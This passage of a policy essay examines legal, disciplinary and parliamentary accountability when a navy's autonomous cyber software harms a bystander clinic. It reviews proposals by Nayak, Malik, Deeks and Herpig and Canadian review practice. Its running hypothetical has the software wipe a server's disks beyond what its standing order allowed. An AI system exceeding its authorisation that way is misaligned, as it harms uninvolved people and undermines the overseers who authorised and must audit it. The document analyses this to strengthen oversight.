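Germany's rule for uninvolved third parties is the best of these for the victims of false trails that Bitkom worries about, but it doesn't automatically extend to the BKA, the intelligence services or the navy. In 2016, in a case about a 2009 airstrike near Kunduz in Afghanistan, Germany's highest civil court held that ordinary state liability does not cover the armed forces' combat missions abroad. The Constitutional Court later questioned that exclusion but did not settle the matter.

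The American exclusion is firmer, because the Supreme Court held in 2004 that it applies to any injury suffered abroad, even if officials made the mistake in the United States. The Foreign Claims Act lets the US military pay for injury and property damage from its noncombat activities in other countries, usually up to $100,000. But the military decides whether to pay, and lost bookings may not count as property damage.

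A private operator may be easier to sue than a state. In 2021 an American appeals court refused to give NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, the immunity of the foreign governments it worked for. A foreign court may likewise refuse to treat companies that take part in the August programme as part of the US government.

When a company acts under a civil court order, as Microsoft did against No-IP, American courts normally require it to post security in case the order was wrong. That security protects parties to the case, such as No-IP, but not outsiders like the family that could no longer see an ageing father.

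Contracts also restrict other ways to get compensation. A hosting company's terms often limit this to a credit for the downtime, so a clinic that pays €60 a month might get €2 for a lost day. The company that sold the navy its software has no contract with the clinic, and in many countries people can't recover purely financial losses caused by another party's carelessness without one.

Even a customer may recover little of its losses. After the 2024 outage, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike said the companies' contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, which might let it recover more than the cap. A federal judge dismissed a separate claim by airline passengers.

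New EU rules on defective products will help some bystanders harmed by software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the software was defective and caused the injury. The rules don't cover a clinic's lost income.

### Discipline inside the organisation

An organisation can discipline somebody for carelessness within weeks and without proving a crime, but it needs a standard to judge that person against. An article published in 2026 by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI has recommended. The commander didn't build the system and can't fully audit it. Australia's published doctrine does not yet set out what standard applies to that decision.

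The article is about physical targets, but a duty officer who approves action against a server is in much the same position. Without a standard, a later inquiry can easily blame the officer for whatever went wrong, or excuse everything because the machine recommended it. The article suggests that each unit record which model made the recommendation, the model's confidence level, how people verified the recommendation and whether anyone had doubts about the model's training data. It also suggests requiring a second person's approval above a set level of expected harm.

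Such records also help identify who is responsible. If the software acted within an envelope that lasted too long, whoever approved the envelope is at fault, and the navy would learn nothing from reprimanding the night watch. Discipline is limited because it serves the organisation. The navy can investigate thoroughly and move an officer to another post without ever telling the clinic.

### A proposed duty for states that deploy autonomous weapons

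Nayak, Malik and colleagues (October 2026) proposed in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that the state deploying an autonomous cyber weapon should bear the duty. They define such a weapon as a system that selects its own targets from a set and chooses its actions without live approval. Navy software that is allowed to enter servers it chooses itself would qualify.

One proposal borrows from the EU's rules for large online platforms, which must assess and reduce the risks they create. Before a state used an automated cyber weapon, a panel with at least one independent expert on AI governance would review it. The state would deposit the findings with the International Committee of the Red Cross within 90 days of the weapon being ready. It would answer for harm the weapon caused "regardless of whether a human operator was involved in any individual targeting decision".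 Legislators would have to authorise weapons meant for use against civilian targets.

The review is the most useful part because somebody outside the navy would ask about bystanders before any harm occurred. The draft rule on responsibility is weaker than it looks, because the state avoids responsibility if the degree of human control exceeded a threshold and the harm came from an action outside the software's programmed limits. Existing law does not excuse a state when one of its organs exceeds its limits, so the exception could leave victims worse off.

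The wording is also confused. The rule covers only harm within "the parameters of its deployment authorisation", while the exception covers only harm outside the programmed limits. Both can apply to the same harm only if the programmed limits were narrower than the authorisation. The new rule doesn't cover harm outside the authorisation, so the victim's state would have to rely on the old law.

Nayak and colleagues measure human control with a weighted score. The weights are 0.30 for the ability to override the weapon, 0.25 each for understanding it and predicting it, and 0.10 each for having time to intervene and being able to audit it. The score must exceed this threshold:

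MHC\* = (1 − w)·π + w·(1 − 1/R)

Here w is the weight for override (0.30), R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm (set at 15), and π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian. If π is 1, the threshold is 0.70 + 0.28 = 0.98. If π is 0.2, it falls to 0.14 + 0.28 = 0.42.

That makes sense for a target that somebody has studied. But a navy that hasn't noticed the clinic will think the server is probably the intruder's alone and set π low, so it will face a much easier test because it knows less. At 0.42, even Stuxnet would pass, since Nayak and colleagues give it 0.44. Any version of this test used in practice should require a state to treat an unknown server as civilian.

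The total can also hide a serious weakness. A system that scores 0.60 on override and 1 on everything else gets a total of 0.88, which is enough when π is 0.85. Nayak and colleagues therefore want to check each part separately as well, but their draft treaty text mentions only the total.

They call their weights and thresholds illustrative, and they assume the responsible state has already been identified. Eleven known operations, most of them destructive attacks, scored between 0.19 and 0.66. Their only example that could pass, an imagined defensive system, scored 0.91. Three instances of a language model independently scored the same system at 0.80 to 0.82, below the threshold of 0.875 for a target with π at 0.85. It is therefore unclear whether any real system could pass against such a target.

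Nayak and colleagues found that compensation was close to absent in all eleven cases. Their draft makes the state responsible for harm but sets up no fund, court or claims office through which a clinic could collect compensation. I would start by addressing that gap. A state that wants to use such software could promise to compensate uninvolved owners whether or not anybody was at fault. The cost would also give its navy a reason to look for systems like the clinic's beforehand.

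### The morning after

Suppose the navy's software disables the rented server at ten past six and wipes its disks, outside any armed conflict and without the host state's consent. The clinic loses its bookings for three days, but no patient is hurt. In one version, navy staff had checked at two in the morning and found no other users, but the clinic's system moved to the server afterwards. In another, nobody had checked for other users. In a third, a company licensed by the navy's state disables the server without checking, and the company's own software chose the target.

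| | Navy, after a check at two | Navy, without a check | Licensed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The navy's state, to the host state | The navy's state, to the host state | Probably the licensing state, if the host state can prove the link |
| Criminal liability for the harm to the clinic | **Nobody** | **Nobody**, most likely | **Nobody**, most likely |
| Compensation for the clinic | **Nobody** has to pay it, most likely | Possibly the navy's state, in its own courts | Possibly the company |
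| Discipline | Perhaps whoever let the approval last four hours | The commander | Officials who failed to supervise; the company may lose its licence |

State responsibility is the most dependable answer. Most states that treat sovereignty as a rule would probably regard wiping the disks as a violation. The navy's check does not change that, at least on Schmitt's view that an honest mistake is no excuse. Even if necessity justified the operation, the navy's state might still owe compensation for the damage. But the claim belongs to the host state, which can trade it away in another negotiation and generally has no duty under international law to pass any money on to the clinic.

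The table lists no criminal liability because it covers only the harm to the clinic, which nobody intended. The host state could still prosecute the break-in itself. Navy officers would claim immunity for official acts, while the company's employees would have a weaker claim to it and could risk arrest when travelling abroad.

In an armed conflict, the server would probably be a military objective, so nobody would be guilty of attacking civilians merely because the clinic shared it. A prosecutor would have to show that the attacker knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive, and three days without bookings would fall far short of that. If the attack was lawful, the navy's state would owe the host state nothing for it.

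The clinic is most likely to be left with nothing when it seeks compensation. If someone made the check at two, the clinic can't easily show carelessness and would need a rule like the one for Germany's Federal Police. If nobody checked, it has a good argument, but there may be no court that will hear it, particularly if the navy is American. The company is the most promising defendant because it can't easily claim a state's immunity and may have assets a court can reach.

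All of this assumes that the clinic finds out the navy was responsible. It will see a failed server and an apology from the hosting company, and will probably blame a hardware fault or criminals. Unless the navy tells somebody, only its own people will be in a position to hold anyone to account.

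## Oversight by legislatures and the public

A legislature can require the navy to tell somebody outside its chain of command what its software did. Courts and commissions that approve operations in advance see only a plan, but someone who reviews the results can check whether software allowed to block servers that receive stolen files also blocked servers that only looked suspicious. Outside reviewers can also pass on lessons to the police or a power company, which may run the same product that shut down the clinic's server and which the navy has little reason to warn. Finally, an operation on another country's territory could start a conflict, and in a democracy that risk should not be left to the armed forces alone.

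### How autonomy weakens legislatures

Many countries give parliament a say in sending troops abroad, usually with an exception for sudden attacks. Cyber operations seldom involve troops, and a response to a cyberattack can easily be treated as an emergency, so executives already run most of them without asking parliament. In *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, Deeks (2020) argues that autonomy will weaken legislatures further. Once a state deploys software that can do serious harm outside its own network within seconds, legislators cannot discuss a particular operation beforehand.

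Legislators may also know too little to ask the right questions. It took the US Congress months to get access to the classified 2018 presidential memorandum on cyber operations. Hungary's defence committee had a budget of €4,000 in 2004, too little to pay for much expert advice. Even officials can misunderstand their own systems. In 2013 the US Director of National Intelligence said that the National Security Agency had unintentionally misdescribed its phone-records programme to the court supervising it, because parts of the agency lacked a shared understanding of how the programme worked. Legislators also cannot rely on reporters to find out what happened, because cyber operations have no battlefield for reporters to visit.

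Deeks is less concerned about software that only fends off attacks inside the defender's own network, because executives generally have the power to repel attacks. On that view, parliament can let the navy decide when to isolate a fuel-ordering computer, but it should take an interest in software that may enter a rented server abroad.

Autonomy also shifts power within the executive. In 2016 American agencies argued for weeks over whether to warn the host states before sabotaging computer services used by Islamic State. In autonomous software, the same question becomes a setting that determines whether an attack must wait for the host state's consent. Engineers and military operators may choose that setting long before any attack, without consulting diplomats. Deeks expects technically skilled officials to gain influence at the expense of lawyers and policymakers who don't understand the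 tools.

She also sees how automation could instead give civilian officials more influence than they have over many military operations today. A foreign ministry lawyer who would not be consulted during an urgent operation can help write the rules while engineers are still building the software. The armed forces may not welcome this, so a law or a minister may have to require it.

### Whether logs make up for the loss

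Deeks suggests that transparent algorithms might be easier to audit than human decision-makers. A commander may misremember why he acted against a server, or think of better reasons later. Tamper-evident logs preserve the information the software had when it acted. Auditors can also rerun the same version on a test server with a clinic's system added, but they can't rerun a commander's decision in this way.

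Logs help a great deal with learning from errors, but they contain only what the software detected. The log of the action against the rented server would list the intruder's files but contain nothing about the clinic, so an auditor would also need the hosting company's records. Somebody also has to search the logs competently. Anthropic at first overlooked one of the intrusions recorded in its own logs. If the software contains a large neural network, even a complete record of its inputs and actions may not explain why it took one action rather than another.

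Logs are even less useful for reviewing decisions made during design. They don't show why the navy set no time limit on an approval, or who argued unsuccessfully for one. An overseer would have to look for that in meeting minutes, risk assessments and test reports.

Legislators have more time to examine a tool's design than to review an urgent operation. Deeks proposes that they specify in law where autonomous tools may operate, against which adversaries, with what foreseeable effects, and when the software must stop to prevent escalation. They could also require that effects be reversible or that the software be explainable. If they doubt their expertise, they could appoint independent experts with security clearances to examine how the executive uses the software and report back. They could also ask where the armed forces have already placed tools for later use.

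A law Congress passed in 2018 lets the president and the defense secretary authorise proportionate action in foreign cyberspace if they determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of attacks on the United States. Deeks points out that software relying on this law would have to limit its responses to attacks from those four states.

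### A notice within 72 hours

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that a state notify a parliamentary oversight body within 72 hours of authorising the deployment of certain autonomous systems. The requirement would cover systems that can start cyber operations without live human approval of each one and that the state intends for offensive operations that could affect civilian infrastructure.

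The government would have to confirm in a notice that it had identified internally who deployed the system and which commander knew or should have known what kinds of act it would carry out. It would also confirm that somebody had assessed proportionality, and describe the scope of the targets and the foreseeable collateral effects. The underlying evidence would stay secret. The government would send the notice to a body with a legal right to classified material, such as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, and that body would publish a redacted summary.

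The committee could discourage empty notices by questioning the technical staff who carried out the internal review in closed session. A false notice is easy to write, but several people would struggle to keep a false story consistent under follow-up questions. This seems plausible, though Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of it. They also acknowledge that legislators tend to neglect such laborious checking.

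Their comparison of six parliamentary bodies shows a larger obstacle, which is that the laws granting access to classified material often exclude current operations. All but India's defence committee have some form of access to such material and meet in closed session. Australia's committee may not review any particular operation, past, current or planned. Britain's can normally consider an operation only if the committee and the prime minister agree that it is over. France withholds information about both current operations and the government's instructions about them. Germany's committee oversees the intelligence services, so it could ask about a BND operation but not about one by the navy. Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one of the six, the US congressional intelligence committees, could receive their notice today, and then only about covert action under intelligence law.

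Malik and colleagues base their remedy on the Canadian model, in which a committee of parliamentarians can review any national security activity unless the activity is ongoing and the minister decides that a review would do harm. The minister must give reasons, and can no longer block the review once the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify when the state authorises a system, so that someone outside the executive has a record from the start.

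A government could avoid the duty by never completing the internal finding that triggers it. The law should therefore attach the duty to the authorisation itself, regardless of what the government has established.

The exemption for "purely defensive" tools is at least as easy to exploit. Malik and colleagues included it so the duty wouldn't discourage automated defence, but most governments would call software that breaks into an intruder's server defensive. Deeks's distinction works better. A notice should be due whenever software may act outside the state's own network, whatever the state calls it.

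The proposal also understates what American law already requires. Malik and colleagues write that Congress hears about military cyber operations only in quarterly briefings. But a section of the U.S. Code, *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations*, requires written notice to the congressional defense committees within 48 hours of each sensitive operation. Another section that they cite refers to this duty. Defensive operations also count as sensitive if, for example, their estimated collateral effects or risk of political retaliation is medium or high. However, Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that the section does not change the oversight of some preparatory operations.

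Suppose the navy is American, and its commander authorises action against the rented server at 2:00 on Monday morning. The software disables the server at 6:10. The existing law would require a notice by 6:10 on Wednesday morning, and the October proposal would require one by 2:00 on Thursday morning, about 20 hours later. Neither notice would necessarily mention the clinic. Staff had found no other users when the commander authorised the action, so they could truthfully write that they foresaw no collateral effects. If they still don't know about the clinic on Wednesday, the operation may not even count as sensitive.

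The October proposal has a clearer advantage if the authorisation lasts for months, because the committee then learns about the software before it has done much and can object to its limits. After that, the committee needs reports on individual actions, which a single notice at the beginning can't provide.

### Norms and declarations

Herpig's 2023 paper on active cyber defence is broader and covers everything from buying tools to telling the owners of affected computers. Herpig proposes nine non-binding norms, mainly for operations that break into computers:

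1. Respond to a malicious operation, and don't retaliate.
2. Act at home first, consult allies before acting in their countries, and try to stay out of uninvolved ones.
3. Publish a policy, pass a law and set up oversight.
4. Remember that state practice can shape international law, and build confidence with other states, including rivals.
5. Choose an agency with the necessary skill and the willingness to follow strict rules, under a central authority.
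6. Study the attacker's systems and methods first.
7. Design, buy and test tools carefully, and automate only where people keep responsible control.
8. Aim as narrowly as possible, and avoid third parties, supply chains and critical infrastructure.
9. Treat intrusive operations as a last resort, because each is expensive and does little for security in general.

Herpig wants a warrant before an intrusive operation, or a quick review afterwards if there was no time to get one. An impact assessment should compare the operation with doing nothing and state the conditions for stopping it. A legislative committee should, "where feasible", receive a report after every operation that was intrusive or took place abroad. The agency should also notify targets that don't belong to the adversary, for example within 90 days of the operation's end.

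Ninety days is a long time for a clinic that wants to know why its bookings disappeared. Herpig also suggests that operators leave contact details in their code or in a text file on the affected machine, so that investigators can recognise the operation as defensive. That would work if the navy had only deleted the malware, but wiping the disks would have erased the contact details too.

EU Cyber Direct asks for less and focuses on public statements by governments. Its October 2026 paper proposes a minimum set of facts for every EU member state to disclose and an annex of shared vocabulary. Each state would also make a standing declaration of the legal basis and permissible targets for any operations beyond its own networks. If the navy's state had made such a declaration, the clinic's government would know in advance whether that state claimed a right to enter a server in the clinic's country,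 and could object before it did so.

No government appears to have adopted either set of proposals. The EU Cyber Direct paper is only two months old, but Herpig's norms have been available for three years. Some governments follow parts of them for their own reasons. Australia requires its defence minister's approval for such operations. In 2023 Britain published an account of its National Cyber Force, in which it promised accountable, precise and calibrated operations but said that most of the underlying framework must stay secret.

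The EU also keeps much of its own monitoring secret. According to Hublet's *EU Cyber Census 2025* (2026), the report that tracks the EU's cyber defence policy is classified except for its executive summary. Voluntary declarations may achieve little without a law behind them. *How the EU Implements the UN Cyber Norms*, published by interface, finds that the EU implements international norms most robustly where legislation defines duties and gives overseers powers.

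Canada offers the best evidence of what outside review can do. Its signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), carries out "defensive cyber operations" to stop foreign threats before they reach federal and other systems. Ministers issue standing authorisations for classes of activity. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent body, examined the first of these authorisations in *Communications Security Establishment's Governance of Active and Defensive Cyber Operations*. NSIRA asked CSE to define the classes of activity, the techniques and the intended targets more precisely, and CSE agreed.

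NSIRA's *Review of Communications Security Establishment (CSE)’s Active and Defensive Cyber Operations* then examined actual operations and found them lawful, but identified ways to reduce operational risk. It also recommended that CSE tell the minister that it acquires information under other authorisations during such operations. CSE replied that its applications for 2022–23 already did so. These corrections are modest, but a minister can't really approve an operation without knowing what it involves, and the agency may not notice that it has left something out.

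The Canadian public gets less detailed information. *Intelligence Report in Canada*, from heise, describes a CSE report that mentions a defensive operation after a phishing campaign against federal authorities. The number of operations is harder to find out, and CIPPIC's brief *How Often is CSE Conducting Cyber Operations* examines that question and the transparency problems around it.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

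An intruder who knows that the navy's software isolates a machine after two independent signs of infection will try to leave only one. Deeks warns that if a law permits automated responses only against named states, another state could pose as one of them to provoke a conflict. A public promise never to touch a server used by a clinic would give intruders a reason to rent space on one.

These are good reasons to keep thresholds, detection methods and individual targets secret, but they hardly apply to the legal basis. Germany sets out the powers of its police in a published statute. An intruder who reads it learns what the police may do, but not how they would find his server. A declaration of permissible targets could likewise set out a procedure instead of listing targets. It might state that the navy will ask the host state before entering any server abroad, and name the officials who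 can make an exception.

Without such rules, an ally that finds unfamiliar code on a server can't easily tell whether a friend is removing malware or spying. An uninvolved state may assume hostile intent. It also can't arrange a contact point in advance, and one phone call to such a contact might have saved the clinic's bookings. Herpig quotes two American scholars who complain of governments "yelping about the adversary's punches but classifying one's own", which leaves the public with a distorted idea of who is attacking whom.

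Keeping operations secret from a security-cleared parliamentary committee is harder to justify than keeping them secret from the public. Every additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely, but a committee can judge most operations without knowing the names of sources or the flaws that the software exploits. Officials may dislike publishing rules as much because breaking them would then be embarrassing as because publication could put operations at risk.

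### A report on the clinic's server

Suppose the commander's approval had no expiry time, the software wiped the server's disks, and the clinic lost its bookings for three days. A useful report to the committee might contain these entries (the details and figures are invented for this example).

| Subject | The navy's entry | How the committee can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | At 2:00 the commander allowed the software to disable this server if the theft resumed; no expiry time | The signed order and the software settings in force that night |
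| Legal basis | Necessity; nobody had asked the host state | The legal adviser's note and its date |
| Knowledge of other users | A scan at 2:00 found two abandoned websites; nobody repeated it | The scan and the hosting company's customer records |
| Events | The clinic's system arrived at 6:00; the theft resumed and the software acted at 6:10 | The log at the navy's boundary, compared with the hosting company's |
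| Compliance | The order allowed disabling the server but did not mention wiping it | Separate interviews with the commander and the engineer who set up the command |
| Milder options | The navy could have blocked the traffic; the software did not try | A rerun on a test network |
| Harm | No bookings for three days; no known injuries | The clinic itself |
| Notification | Host state told after two days; clinic not yet told | The letters and any replies |
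| Correction | The software must now get an officer's approval immediately before acting on an outside server | A test in which a new customer appears at the last minute |
| Similar actions this year | 412 blocks, 23 isolations and 3 actions on outside servers; officers reversed 31 of these | A sample that the committee chooses |

The navy could send the first five entries within 48 hours, mark the rest as unknown and complete them later. The total for the year matters because one report can't show whether the clinic was an exception. There are only three actions on outside servers, so the committee could examine them all, including any that seemed to go well. For the 412 blocks, a random sample would be enough.

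The harm entry is the least reliable. If the navy never learns about the clinic, it will write "none known", and the report will look like one from a successful operation. The committee should require the navy to state how it checked for harm, such as by asking the hosting company who was on the server at 6:10.

A public version could leave out the server's address, the intruder's methods and the scan. It could still say that the navy disabled a server in another country, that a medical provider lost service for three days, and that a specific rule has changed as a result, naming the rule. It should also tell owners of affected systems where to complain. The hosting company has the customer list and the exact time of the failure, so it may be the first to connect the failure to the navy's operation.
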